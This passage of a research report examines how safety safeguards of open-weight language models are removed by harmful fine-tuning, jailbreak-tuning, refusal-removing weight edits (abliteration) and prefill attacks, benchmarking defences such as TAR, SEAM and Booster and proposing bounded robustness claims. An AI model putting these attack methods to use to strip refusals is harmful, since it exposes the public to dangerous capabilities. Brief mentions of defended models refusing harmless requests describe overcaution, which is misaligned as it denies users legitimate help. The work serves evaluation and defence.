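Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 26 attacks they chose themselves, and O'Brien and colleagues ran their main attack at a single learning rate. An attacker can try other attacks or settings. Qi and Wei's group did this by hand in 2024, and an attack on TAR whose results had varied widely between runs worked consistently once they changed its warm-up and learning-rate schedule. Hossain and colleagues automated this process with TamperBench, a toolkit that runs a sweep, meaning it searches many attack configurations for the most damaging one.

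### How the search works

TamperBench has nine attacks. Two train the model on ordinary books, one with full-parameter fine-tuning and one with LoRA, to imitate a user who means no harm. Two others use the same two methods on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and a fifth uses a French translation of the harmful data. Three are versions of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model to comply when a request comes with a particular phrase, such as a statement of the current year or a claim that the answer is for education. The ninth adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, without changing the weights.

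The toolkit runs 40 trials of each fine-tuning attack on each model. In each trial, a program called Optuna picks the attack's settings, and the toolkit fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model with them and measures the result on StrongREJECT and MMLU-Pro. Optuna uses the scores from earlier trials to move the search towards settings that have worked.

| Setting | Values the search can choose |
|---|---|
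| Learning rate | anything from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ |
| Training steps | 16, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 |
| Learning-rate schedule | constant, or falling along a cosine curve |
| Chat template (the markers that separate user from model) | plain, instruction and response, or generic chat |
| LoRA rank (the size of the added matrices) | 8, 16, 32 or 64 |

Hossain and colleagues fixed the other settings, using 1,350 training examples, batches of 16 and the AdamW optimiser. Even without counting different learning rates, the options in the table give 144 LoRA attacks, so 40 trials can't cover them all. The ninth attack takes seven or eight times as much computing as a fine-tuning run, so the group ran it only once per model, with fixed settings. A full test therefore takes 320 fine-tuning runs, 40 for each of the other eight attacks.

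When the trials finish, the toolkit discards every attacked model that has lost more than 10% of its MMLU-Pro score and reports the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest. That score is a lower bound on R(B) for δ = 0.1 and a budget of 40 runs of at most 1,024 steps each.

### What happens without the limit

Qwen3-8B answered 59% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly before any attack. Its accuracy fell to 18% under the full-parameter attack that Hossain and colleagues selected solely for having the highest StrongREJECT score. Random guessing would score about 10%. To stay within the 10% limit on relative accuracy loss, the model would have had to score at least 53%.

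A model this damaged can still get a high StrongREJECT score by giving fluent, detailed but wrong instructions, because the grader rewards specific, convincing answers without checking whether they are right. Counting this as a successful attack would exaggerate the danger. It would also make defences that wreck the model under attack, such as SEAM, look like failures when they had worked as intended.

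Optuna searches only for a higher StrongREJECT score, and the toolkit applies the utility limit afterwards by removing models that lost too much general ability. Some of the 40 trials may therefore use learning rates so high that the resulting models are all excluded. A search that rewarded both harmfulness and general ability might find higher-scoring attacks within the limit, which is another reason to treat the published scores as lower bounds.

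The limit also affects the result. In the first version of the study, raising it from 10% to 20% increased the harmfulness of three Qwen3 models and one defended Llama model by at least 0.10. Neither limit is obviously right, because losing a fifth of the model's ability might not bother someone who wants abusive messages but would matter to someone who wants help with a hard technical problem.

There is a measurement problem as well. That first version used only 140 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that gets 45% right, the standard error is

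√(0.45 × 0.55 / 140) ≈ 0.042

or 4.2 percentage points, while the limit allows a loss of 4.5. Asking the same questions before and after the attack removes some of this error, but a few models probably pass or fail by luck. More questions would help, and they cost little compared with the training.

### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attack. They had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, and some were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. The TAR version did somewhat better than the original, scoring 0.12 lower under its worst attack. But before any attack, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

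Part of this gap came from formatting. The TAR model did not give the letter of its chosen option in 22% of responses, usually writing out the option's text instead, and the automatic marking counted those answers as wrong. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model mark the responses, the score rose to 24%, still far below the 40% or more that the other published defences kept.

The utility limit doesn't catch this loss, because it compares the attacked model with the same model before the attack. An attacker who starts from the TAR model has to keep only 90% of its 18% score, rather than 90% of the original model's 45%. A test of a defence therefore also needs Rosati and colleagues' stability condition, which compares the defended model with the original.

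The group strengthened the attacks between versions of their study. The first version used 64 harmful examples for direct harmful fine-tuning and mixed 2% harmful data into harmless text for jailbreak-tuning. The later version uses 1,350 harmful examples for both and allows twice as many steps. The lowest worst-case score among the 21 models rose from 0.68 to 0.74, and TAR's apparent advantage shrank by nearly half, from 0.21 to 0.12, without any change to the defence. The group changed several attack settings at once, so the increase can't be attributed to any one of them.

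The choice of grader also matters. Hossain and colleagues scored responses with GPT-4o-mini, following the StrongREJECT instructions, and again with a small Gemma model fine-tuned to imitate such scores. Under the Gemma grader, a defence called CRL lowered the average score over the malicious attacks by 0.06. The paper's first version reported a reduction of 0.25 for CRL using GPT-4o-mini. The graders may not account for the whole difference, but a developer quoting either number should name the grader.

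A high harmfulness score after an attack doesn't always mean the safeguard was weak. Llama 3 models that Meta had trained to follow instructions were mostly more harmful after attacks than the pretrained versions. In the group's first analysis, the two kinds refused about equally often, but the instruction-trained models wrote better answers.

### Seven defences on three base models

Published defences come with different code, models and tests, so Hossain and colleagues reimplemented seven of them in TamperBench and applied them to three base models. They first checked that each new version worked, usually by repeating a result from the original paper or running a similar test.

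| Defence | What it tries to do | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | reduce what one harmful training step achieves | harmfulness after a LoRA attack on Llama-2-7B fell from 0.18 to 0.03 |
| CRL | group the activations of harmful prompts together | success of an automated prompt attack fell from 15% to 5% |
| CTRL | rewrite training data into more predictable text | harmfulness after a LoRA attack fell from 0.58 to 0.37 |
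| RSN-Tune | retrain the neurons that respond to harmful requests | no clear benefit, even with the original code |
| SDD | answer harmful requests with fluent irrelevance | resisted fine-tuning on 10 examples |
| T-Vaccine | refuse while training disturbs selected layers | 7% harmful answers after an attack with 10% harmful data |
| TAR | resist simulated fine-tuning | average over five attacks fell from 0.760 to 0.717 |

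Six of the seven safeguards passed some version of their own test, though TAR's gain was small. These checks were much narrower than a sweep, and one didn't involve fine-tuning.

Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy on the Llama 3 models with 8 billion weights from about 40% to about 8%, slightly worse than guessing. The CTRL model kept repeating an answer from one of the example questions in its prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture of data produced the same behaviour, so the fault probably lies in the data or the training settings and not in CTRL's rewriting. The T-Vaccine model also copied example answers, and it refused too much when given no examples. The original T-Vaccine paper measured ability only after further fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, so it would not have shown this loss.

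### One defence, two budgets

Defences that fail a sweep can still withstand a smaller attack. Hossain and colleagues tested this with a weakened attack of at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful training data. They also tuned the defence, using Optuna to adjust 12 of Booster's settings over 30 trials to minimise harmfulness after this attack. The settings included the strength of Booster's penalty and the number of harmful examples it trained on.

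On Qwen3-8B, the weakened attack produced a harmfulness score of 0.56 without a defence and 0.07 with the tuned Booster. Against the strong attack, which didn't have these restrictions, every defence in the comparison had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82.

If the developer's threshold φ is 0.5, the weakened attack is already enough to defeat the undefended model, because 0.56 exceeds it. Booster moves the crossing budget to somewhere between the weakened attack and the strong one. The developer could then consider making one of two bounded claims:

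- After at most 64 steps of fine-tuning on data that is 2% harmful, Qwen3-8B with tuned Booster scores below 0.5 on StrongREJECT.
- After fine-tuning with the strong attack's budget, the same model scores below 0.5 on StrongREJECT.

The measurements support the first claim and contradict the second. The statement "Booster makes Qwen3-8B resistant to harmful fine-tuning" covers both claims, so it would be wrong about the more important attack.

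The two budgets differ greatly. At 16 examples a step, a 64-step run processes 1,024 examples, of which about 20 would be harmful. The longest run in the main search processes up to 16,384, all of them harmful in the malicious attacks. That is still only a tenth of the 160,000 sequences in O'Brien and colleagues' largest attack, which suggests the strong attack isn't especially strong.

The first claim would still be useful to a company that sells fine-tuning of a closed model. The company can limit the number of steps and screen customers' data, which is why earlier researchers hid small amounts of harmful data among harmless text. Someone who has downloaded the weights doesn't have to hide harmful data or stop after 64 steps. For an open-weight model, the weakened attack mostly represents users who include a little harmful data by accident.

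The evidence for the first claim also has a gap. The tuning targeted the weakened configuration that had worked best on the undefended model, but an attacker would look for settings that work on the defended one. A new search limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data might find a score above 0.07. Zloczower and colleagues point out that claims of robustness often fail when attackers adapt to the defence.

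*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* found a similar pattern when it attacked its own defence, BECON, alongside TAR and RepNoise, using harmful data from BeaverTails and a range of settings. RepNoise was stronger than BECON at some settings of moderate strength, but under the strongest attacks all three defences reached similar harmful scores. The paper concludes that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. A ranking of defences at one attack budget may therefore be a poor guide to their ranking at another.

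### What a failed search is worth

A successful search is strong evidence because it produces a model that complies with harmful requests and has kept most of its ability, and anyone can check the result by running the same settings again. A failed search only means that the program didn't find such a model. *Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities*, by Che, Casper and colleagues, makes the same point about testing a model through its prompts, which can only give a lower bound on its worst behaviour.

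How reassuring a failed search is depends partly on the number of trials. If the program picked configurations at random, the earlier formula for repeated attempts would apply, with p as the share of the search space that succeeds. With 40 trials, the program has an 87% chance of finding an attack that works in 5% of the space, but only a 33% chance if it works in 1%. Raising that 33% to 95% takes about 300 trials. By the same 95% standard, 40 random failures are compatible with successful attacks making up as much as 7% of the space. Optuna should do better than random choice when nearby settings give similar scores, because it can use the trend to choose later trials, but not when a defence fails only in a small, isolated region.

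For example, suppose an attack works only at learning rates between 2×10⁻⁴ and 3×10⁻⁴, and only with one of the three chat templates. The search spreads its learning rates evenly on a logarithmic scale over three powers of ten, so this range covers about 6% of the scale. With only one template in three working, the attack succeeds in about 2% of the search space. Forty random trials would miss that 2% entirely 45% of the time.

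Running more trials can't find attacks that the search space leaves out. Hossain and colleagues tested two such omissions with LoRA attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, running 70 trials of each variant. Allowing two other optimisers made little difference, and the best attacks still used AdamW. Increasing the harmful data from 64 to 3,000 examples gave higher scores, with the strongest trials reaching about 0.7 at similar levels of general ability. Hundreds of trials with only 64 examples could have missed these stronger attacks. The current search has 1,350 examples but still has no warm-up setting and no runs longer than 1,024 steps.

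A sweep also becomes a weaker test when a developer uses it repeatedly. If the developer adjusts a defence until the sweep's attacks fail, the defence may have adapted to those attacks, much as Booster adapted to the weakened attack. The developer could reduce this risk by keeping some attacks out of the tuning, or by asking another group to design the final test.

It is also hard to tell from a sweep why a defence failed, because the strongest attack may differ from the weaker ones in several settings at once. Zloczower and colleagues varied only the length of the attack, so they could attribute the lost protection to continued training. A developer who wants to repair a defence needs experiments like this as well as a sweep.

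### The cost of a sweep

In the first version of their study, Hossain and colleagues put the attack on the prompt's internal numbers at about three hours on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, and said this was comparable to a whole 40-trial search. In the later version, with more data and longer runs, the same attack costs only seven or eight times as much as one fine-tuning run. One run therefore takes roughly 0.4 GPU-hours, and a full test of one model takes

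320 × 0.4 + 3 ≈ 131 GPU-hours

This comes to about $360 at the H100 price used earlier, $2.74 an hour, though an A100 would probably cost less. By the same reasoning, the first version's test would have taken about 27 GPU-hours, so the stronger attacks cost about five times as much to test.

These estimates presumably apply to models with about 8 billion weights. The same test on a 70-billion-weight model would take about 1,150 GPU-hours and cost $3,100. Testing seven defences on each of three 8-billion-weight models would cost about $7,500, plus the cost of training the defences. That would be a significant expense for an academic group, and running several seeds or 300 trials instead of 40 would increase it.

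Model size affected the group's own testing, and its runs on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, were only preliminary. Its attack on Llama-3-70B-Instruct with 64 harmful examples was enough to show that the model is vulnerable, but a low score from such a small test would have been poor evidence of safety. Misuse of larger models is likely to matter most, so it would be a mistake to run fewer trials on them.

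A few thousand dollars is a trivial cost for a company releasing a large model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open-weight release. Yet according to Casper and colleagues, the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no tampering tests. They also note that few tools existed for running such tests, a gap that TamperBench partly fills.

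### Scoring the whole run

A sweep reports the state of each model at the end of its attack, so it can't distinguish a safeguard that failed at step 50 from one that lasted until step 400. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, built a benchmark around this difference. They fine-tune a model for 500 steps and test it every 100. At each test they calculate

TRS(t) = (1 − WMDP biology accuracy) × general ability

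where general ability is the average score on MMLU and two other tests. The final score, which they call the tamper resistance integral, is the area under this curve, and the published values are on the scale of an average over the run.

Suppose two models have a general ability of 0.6 throughout, and fine-tuning raises their WMDP accuracy from 30% to 70%. The product then falls from 0.42 to 0.18. Its average over the run is 0.37 if the drop happens at step 400 and 0.20 if it happens at step 50. A test at step 500 would give the same result for both models.

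Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models. The TAR version of Llama 3 8B came last, with a score of 0.145 in their ranking but 0.161 in their discussion of it. It did very well on safety and very badly on general ability, which is consistent with the loss that Hossain and colleagues measured. Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358, although it has no special defence against tampering. A model scores higher if it lacks knowledge of hazardous biology, whatever the reason, so an undefended model can beat a defended one. The highest-scoring defended Llama 3 model scored 0.321, only 0.005 more than the undefended Llama 3.1, a negligible difference when each test has 100 questions.

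The attack is also much narrower than a sweep. All the main runs used full-parameter training with a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ and batches of 8, and differed only in their data. Dahlgren and Muhamed report that the scores stayed stable when they varied the settings. But a run's average can stay stable while its worst point changes, and an attacker would keep the weights from that point. A sweep that saved each model's scores every 100 steps would provide the information that both benchmarks are meant to provide.

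### Whether sweeps overstate real attackers

A defender could object that few attackers would run 320 experiments on a model, or even 40. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* raises a similar concern, warning that a full search may overstate the strength of a single attack. It therefore also tests attacks that try fewer configurations, chosen at random or with a separate set of validation questions.

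The warning is partly statistical, because the highest of 40 scores partly reflects luck. If 40 configurations all had a true score of 0.50 and each measurement had a random error of 0.03, the highest score would average about 0.56. Some of that luck can be a real gain for the attacker, who keeps the more harmful model if a lucky seed produced one. But a model that merely happened to do well on the test questions is no more harmful than the others. Testers can distinguish these cases by saving the highest-scoring model's weights and testing the model again on new questions.

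The rest of the objection concerns who the attackers are. This matters little for ordinary safety-trained models, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 over the malicious attacks and an attacker would need little searching. It matters more for TAR. With the Gemma grader, the TAR model averaged 0.41 over the malicious attacks, against 0.76 for the undefended model, but with GPT-4o-mini as the grader its worst score was only 0.12 below the undefended model's. An attacker who used only one type of attack would often do badly against TAR, even after 40 trials, but one who tried every type would probably succeed. TAR therefore helps against casual users, but only until a more patient attacker publishes the altered weights.

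I think it would be sensible to report more of what the sweep already produces. The best scores after 1, 5, 10 and 40 trials would show how recovery increases with the number of attempts, and readers could choose the number that fits the attacker they worry about. The trials would have to be in random order for this to work, since Optuna bases its later choices on earlier ones.

### What the search left out

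TamperBench's published results cover only refusals. Hossain and colleagues say the toolkit can also test models that lack hazardous knowledge, but they haven't run those tests. The results therefore don't contradict O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtered models resisted 10,000 steps. A sweep against filtered models would be valuable, but it would need a different measure of success, such as WMDP accuracy, and a much wider choice of data, because the attacker has to supply the missing facts.

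Most of the 21 models are also small, and the group's main searches covered only eight kinds of fine-tuning and one attack on the model's numerical representation of the prompt. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that worst-case tests include other changes, such as pruning (deleting some of the weights) and merging one model with another. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources.

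## Attacks that need no training steps

People who run a model on their own computers can edit its weights directly, change its activations while it runs, or write the first words of its reply. None of these attacks takes a training step, so a claim that a safeguard withstands 1,000 or 10,000 steps of fine-tuning doesn't cover them.

Such an attack uses zero training steps, so it fits within every budget counted in steps. The recovery curve should start at R(0), the worst score that any zero-step attack can reach, rather than at the untouched model's score. If R(0) exceeds the developer's threshold φ, the crossing budget is zero steps, no matter how many steps of fine-tuning the safeguard would withstand.

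### Removing a refusal without training

Direct edits change a model's weights or activations by calculation instead of training. In many safety-trained models, refusing depends largely on one pattern in the activations. An edit called abliteration removes this pattern and, with it, most refusals. According to *INSEP* (2026), an attacker needs only a small set of prompts to prepare the edit, and open-source tools automate it.

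In a prefill attack, the user writes the start of the model's reply without changing the model. A language model generates each word based on the text before it, and refusals usually appear in the first few words, so a model given a cooperative opening may continue from there. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* points out that open-weight models support prefilling natively.

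### SEAM and TAR under edits

Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026) tested both kinds of attack in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They made two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one with SEAM, which makes harmful training damage the model, and one with TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning. They then gave each model harmful requests from three test sets, and a separate language model judged whether the answers were harmful. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of requests that produced a harmful answer.

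| Test set | Model | No attack | Prefilling | Direct edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Undefended | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | Undefended | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | Undefended | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
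| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

Direct edits raised the success rate against SEAM from 2% to 73% on BeaverTails, and to over 90% on the other two sets, almost as high as for the undefended model. An attacker who takes no training steps never triggers SEAM's trap. TAR resisted better, with the success rate rising from 5% to 26% on BeaverTails. On HarmBench, though, the TAR model answered 29% of the harmful requests before any attack, four times the undefended model's rate.

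Prefilling had little effect on these models, but it raised the success rate against SEAM on a small Qwen model from 1% to 34%. On a Llama model with three billion weights, edits alone broke SEAM 41% of the time, and edits with prefilling broke it 80% of the time. Kuo and colleagues used a single fixed opening throughout, so a better opening might raise the low figures.

Their TAR models may also have been weaker than the original, because they simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps during training, while Tamirisa and colleagues simulated 64. The shorter simulated attacks could have affected resistance to fine-tuning, but the original TAR didn't simulate direct edits either.

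The edits did little damage to general ability. After one edit chosen in advance, SEAM's MMLU accuracy fell from 63.0% to 61.5%, and TAR's rose from 47.4% to 48.4%. Both would stay within the one-tenth limit on utility loss that Hossain and colleagues used. On everyday instructions, however, the edited TAR model's answers overlapped about a quarter less with the reference answers than before.

### Ninety-six tries per request

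The figures for direct edits come from a search. For the eight-billion-weight models, Kuo and colleagues tried 96 configurations of the edit and counted a request as broken if any of them produced a harmful answer. Their smaller searches did less well, as these results on BeaverTails show:

| Configurations tried on each request | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 5% |
| 1, at random | 4% | 5% |
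| 10, at random | 26% | 15% |
| 20, at random | 39% | 19% |
| 1, chosen in advance | 58% | 6% |
| All 96 | 73% | 26% |

Ten configurations chosen in advance recovered about 85% of the full search's success rate on average. Against TAR, they reached only 15%, no better than ten chosen at random.

Whether this way of counting is fair depends on the attacker. Suppose 96 edited copies of a model each answer a different 1% of harmful requests. This method gives the attack a 96% success rate, although no copy answers more than 1%. The 96% figure is right for an attacker who has one request, can try it on every copy and can recognise a good answer. The 1% figure is right for an attacker who wants to publish a single altered model for others to use. R(B) also measures the 1%, because it scores one attacked model at a time.

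The search also gives the attacked model more chances than the unattacked one, which answers each request once. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many conclusions about which systems are safer come from success rates that aren't comparable. A fairer baseline here would give the unedited model 96 tries as well. This would probably change little for SEAM, because a single edited model already answered 58% of the requests. It could matter a lot for TAR, because one edit chosen in advance reached 6% and the unedited model scored 5%, so nearly all of the increase to 26% came from trying many edits.

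With so many tries, even rare mistakes by the judge add up. Suppose it wrongly marks 0.3% of safe answers as harmful, independently each time. The chance of at least one mistake in 96 answers is

1 − (1 − 0.003)⁹⁶ ≈ 25%

which is almost the whole of TAR's 26%. Real mistakes are probably not independent, because a judge that misreads one answer to a request is likely to misread similar ones, and the effect would then be smaller. Having people read the answers from the TAR model would settle the matter. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* takes a step in this direction by using several judges and checking them against a small set of human labels.

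Other results in the same paper make TAR look much worse. When Kuo and colleagues used a different judge on BeaverTails requests, edits succeeded 83% of the time against TAR, 98% against SEAM and 99% against the undefended model. Their HarmBench figure for TAR under the full search is 33% in one comparison and 77% in another. TAR seems to resist edits better than SEAM, but these numbers are too inconsistent to show by how much.

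### A partial defence

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's idea to edits. During training, ART simulates an edit, then adjusts the original weights so that the edited model is worse at producing harmful answers. Developers can add it to another defence. The paper reports that ART reduces attack success by 10 to 20 percentage points.

On Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google, adding ART lowered the success rate of direct edits from 80% to 64% for SEAM and from 76% to 55% for TAR. The drop was larger for the undefended model, from 93% to 49%, but ART also made that model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. ART by itself did not reduce the success of fine-tuning in a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where fine-tuning succeeded 76.6% of the time without ART and 76.8% with it.

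An attacker could also use a different edit from the one ART simulates. *INSEP* warns that robustness gained by training against one estimate of the refusal pattern is tied to that estimate. It also reports that researchers had tested each earlier defence of this kind against at most one type of abliteration. Its own comparison covers seven defences, five attacks and eight models.

The two papers suggest different ways to strengthen a defence. Kuo and colleagues found that, after an edit, TAR's activations separated harmful from harmless requests more clearly than SEAM's did, and they suspect that a strong safeguard depends on this separation. *INSEP* instead trains a model to separate these requests less along the pattern that edits target, while still refusing harmful ones. Both could be right if a model can recognise harmful requests through several patterns, so that removing one leaves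 the others.

### Resistance to fine-tuning as an incomplete notion

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests three models against attacks that need no training. They are Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba; SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built safety into its pretraining; and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructive safeguard. One group of attacks combines malicious system prompts with prefilling, and the other removes refusals from the models' activations.

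The paper reports substantial increases in harmful responses, and finds that safeguards meant to withstand harmful fine-tuning are brittle against these easier attacks. It argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, and that developers should test for attacks on prompts, activations and weights before releasing a model and have safeguards at each level. The argument is convincing where people run the model themselves, because they can pick whichever attack is easiest.

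Fine-tuning tests can still help predict other attacks. Che and colleagues found that the success of tampering attacks predicted the success of held-out prompt attacks, and usually gave a cautious estimate of it. But they studied methods for suppressing knowledge, and a defence designed specifically to stop fine-tuning can break this relationship, as happened with SEAM. In its developers' tests, harmfulness was close to zero after most fine-tuning attacks, which would have been a very poor prediction of the 73% that edits achieved.

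### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

Removing a model's refusals lets an attacker use any capability the model already has. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, uses the term "safety gap" for the difference between what a model will do at release and what it can do without its safeguards. Its *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025) measures this gap using fine-tuning and refusal removal. In tests on Llama 3 models, larger models had greater dangerous capabilities once their safeguards were removed. Removing refusals from a larger model therefore exposes more dangerous capability, and an edit can do this without training at any model size.

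Unlearning helps only partly. Che and colleagues undid state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps of fine-tuning. An attacker who found a way to reach the hidden knowledge without training would not need even those steps.

An edit that removes refusals should uncover very little in a model that never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues did not give their filtered models the usual chat training, so trained refusals can't explain the models' low scores at release. The filtered models did answer well when the missing facts were in the prompt, so an attacker can still supply those facts without any training steps. For such a model, R(0) depends mainly on which documents the attacker can find.

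### Units for attacks without training

Compute, which works well for fine-tuning, is almost useless here. Kuo and colleagues used 256 prompts to prepare their edits. At an assumed 50 tokens each, running them once through a model with eight billion weights takes

2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 256 × 50 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

or less than half a second on an H100 at the speed used earlier. That is about one 60,000th of the compute in O'Brien and colleagues' largest attack. Generating and judging answers for every configuration takes longer, but the cost is still small. Configurations tried, prompts used and hours of skilled work say more about the effort.

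Testers who count configurations should state whether the attacker must try them once per model or once per request. With a single edit that works on 58% of requests, the attacker generates one answer for each new request, whereas the search behind the 73% figure generates up to 96. As with fine-tuning, the count should include the configurations testers tried while choosing the best one.

It is less clear whether larger models need a larger search. Kuo and colleagues say they don't, because 20 random configurations recovered 64% of the full search's success rate on one-billion-weight models and 66% on eight-billion-weight models. But the share calculated from their figures for three-billion-weight models is only about 43%.

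Testers should separately count the prompts used to prepare the edit, choose a configuration and test the result. The first two counts measure the attacker's effort, and the third determines how precise the success rate is. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* uses 100 prompts for each system, split evenly between harmful and harmless. A success rate near 50% measured on 50 harmful prompts has a standard error of about seven percentage points. More prompts would reduce that error, but they wouldn't show how well untried attacks work. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) likewise separates gaps in evidence that more data can close from those it can't.

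Hours of skilled work are the hardest to measure, and Kuo and colleagues don't report any. The hours needed depend heavily on the tools available. Finding an edit that defeats a new defence might take a specialist days, but applying a known edit with an automated tool needs little skill. Testers could record how long they worked, how experienced they were and which tools they started with. A failure after two hours with a standard tool would then be weaker evidence that the defence works than a failure after two weeks by people who had studied it.

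## Writing claims that state their budget and expire

SEAM withstood nearly all the fine-tuning attacks in its developers' tests, but direct edits that needed no training later got harmful answers to 73% of requests. Simply calling the method "tamper-resistant" would therefore have been too broad. Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should either test a general claim of durability against all the ways an attacker might modify the weights, or limit the claim to a stated set of attacks and test thoroughly within it.

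A bounded claim is a claim that a safeguard holds against stated attacks up to a stated budget. An expiring claim is a bounded claim that also lapses on a stated date, or when a stated event occurs, unless someone tests it again.

### Safes and security products

Makers of physical safes already sell them on bounded claims. Qi and colleagues cite the TL-15 rating from Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing company. A safe with this rating is certified to withstand an expert attacker with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Only the time testers spend using their tools counts toward the 15 minutes, and the rating covers only the door and front face. Safes with higher ratings withstand longer attacks, or cutting torches as well as drills. A shopkeeper whose guards arrive within ten minutes can expect a TL-15 safe to be enough against burglars who attack it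 from the front.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, has a finer scale. Evaluators add up points for five factors to estimate the "attack potential" an attacker would need to succeed. The table gives the points from version 3.1 of the standard's evaluation methodology and shows how each factor applies to someone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

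| Factor | Points | Attacker with downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, rising to 19 for over six months | depends on the safeguard |
| Skill | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields | depends on the safeguard and the tools available |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 if public, up to 11 if closely guarded | 0, unless the developer keeps the defence secret |
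| Access | 0 if unlimited, up to 10 if difficult | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 if standard, up to 9 for several custom-built tools | 0 for rented GPUs |

A total below 10 counts as basic, 14 to 19 as moderate, and 25 or more as beyond high. An attack scores 3 points if a proficient person can apply a known edit in an afternoon, and 16 if it takes an expert two to three months. A developer who publishes the weights gives up the points for access, and usually those for knowledge, so the safeguard can earn points only by making the attack slow or hard to devise. The scale is coarse, but it includes skill and working time, which a budget in steps leaves out.

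### Where the comparison fails

A time limit makes sense for a safe because the burglar has to finish before someone comes. An attacker fine-tuning a model can keep going past the budget at which its testers stopped, because they work in private, can return to a clean copy of the weights after each failure, and can rent more GPUs to try many configurations at once.

A burglar who opens one TL-15 safe has to start again on the next, but a person who removes a model's safeguard can upload the altered weights for everyone else. Evaluators of smart cards score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it, and for a published model, repeating it takes almost no work. The budget in a claim is therefore the resources needed by the first person in the world who succeeds and shares the result, and that person is likely to be more skilled and patient than the average attacker.

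So resistance up to a stated budget only delays attackers of an open-weight model and somewhat deters people who won't spend that budget themselves and can't find an altered copy. The value of the delay depends on how long it lasts, a question that doesn't arise for a TL-15 rating.

### What a bounded claim must state

Most of the entries below come from mistakes that researchers have already made.

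- The exact checkpoint, meaning the particular saved version of the weights. TAR's developers released two versions of their biosecurity model. Qi and colleagues found that wrapping the questions in the model's chat format raised the first version's WMDP accuracy from about 25% to over 45%, but didn't raise the second version's. A hash, a short code computed from the weights file, identifies the version beyond doubt.
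- The safeguard and the test of it, including the prompt format and the grader. A model can keep its ignorance of virology and lose its refusals.
- The classes of attack that the claim covers, and those it leaves out. The claim should distinguish attacks that nobody tried from attacks that worked.
- The budget in every unit: steps, batch size, tokens, compute, number of attempts and hours of skilled work. A dollar figure needs a price and a date.
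- The configurations and seeds. When Qi's group repeated three published attacks on TAR five times each, every one of them recovered over 60% accuracy at least once, although two of the three had failed completely in the original tests.
- The worst result, whatever the average was.
- The utility limit for the attacked model, and the released model's own ability on several tests. The second TAR version lost far more on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, than on MMLU, falling from about 75% to 5%.
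- The threshold, and the reason for choosing it.
- Who ran the tests, whether they had a stake in the result, and whether they designed attacks around the defence.

One test of general ability may be enough for the utility limit. Hossain and colleagues compared MMLU-Pro with four other tests of ability. When tampering lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least a tenth, its score on each of the others also fell by at least a tenth in 79% to 89% of cases, depending on the test. TAR's mathematics score is a reason to test the defended model more widely before release.

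### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose a developer releases a chat model with eight billion weights and announces, "Our model is resistant to harmful fine-tuning." The table shows the sentence rewritten one clause at a time, using invented results.

| Vague claim | Bounded claim |
|---|---|
| "Our model" | Version 1.2, identified by the hash of its weights file, |
| "is resistant" | scored at most 0.24 on StrongREJECT, where our threshold is 0.30, using the standard chat format and GPT-4o-mini as grader, |
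| "to harmful fine-tuning" | after full-parameter or LoRA fine-tuning on a public set of 16,000 harmful examples. |
| (no budget) | Each attack ran for up to 1,000 steps, with 16 examples of 256 tokens per step. |
| (no number of attempts) | The score is the worst of 650 runs: 300 random configurations of each method, then five repeats of the ten strongest with new seeds. |
| (no utility limit) | We excluded attacked models that lost more than a tenth of their MMLU-Pro score. Version 1.2 scores within one point of the undefended model. |
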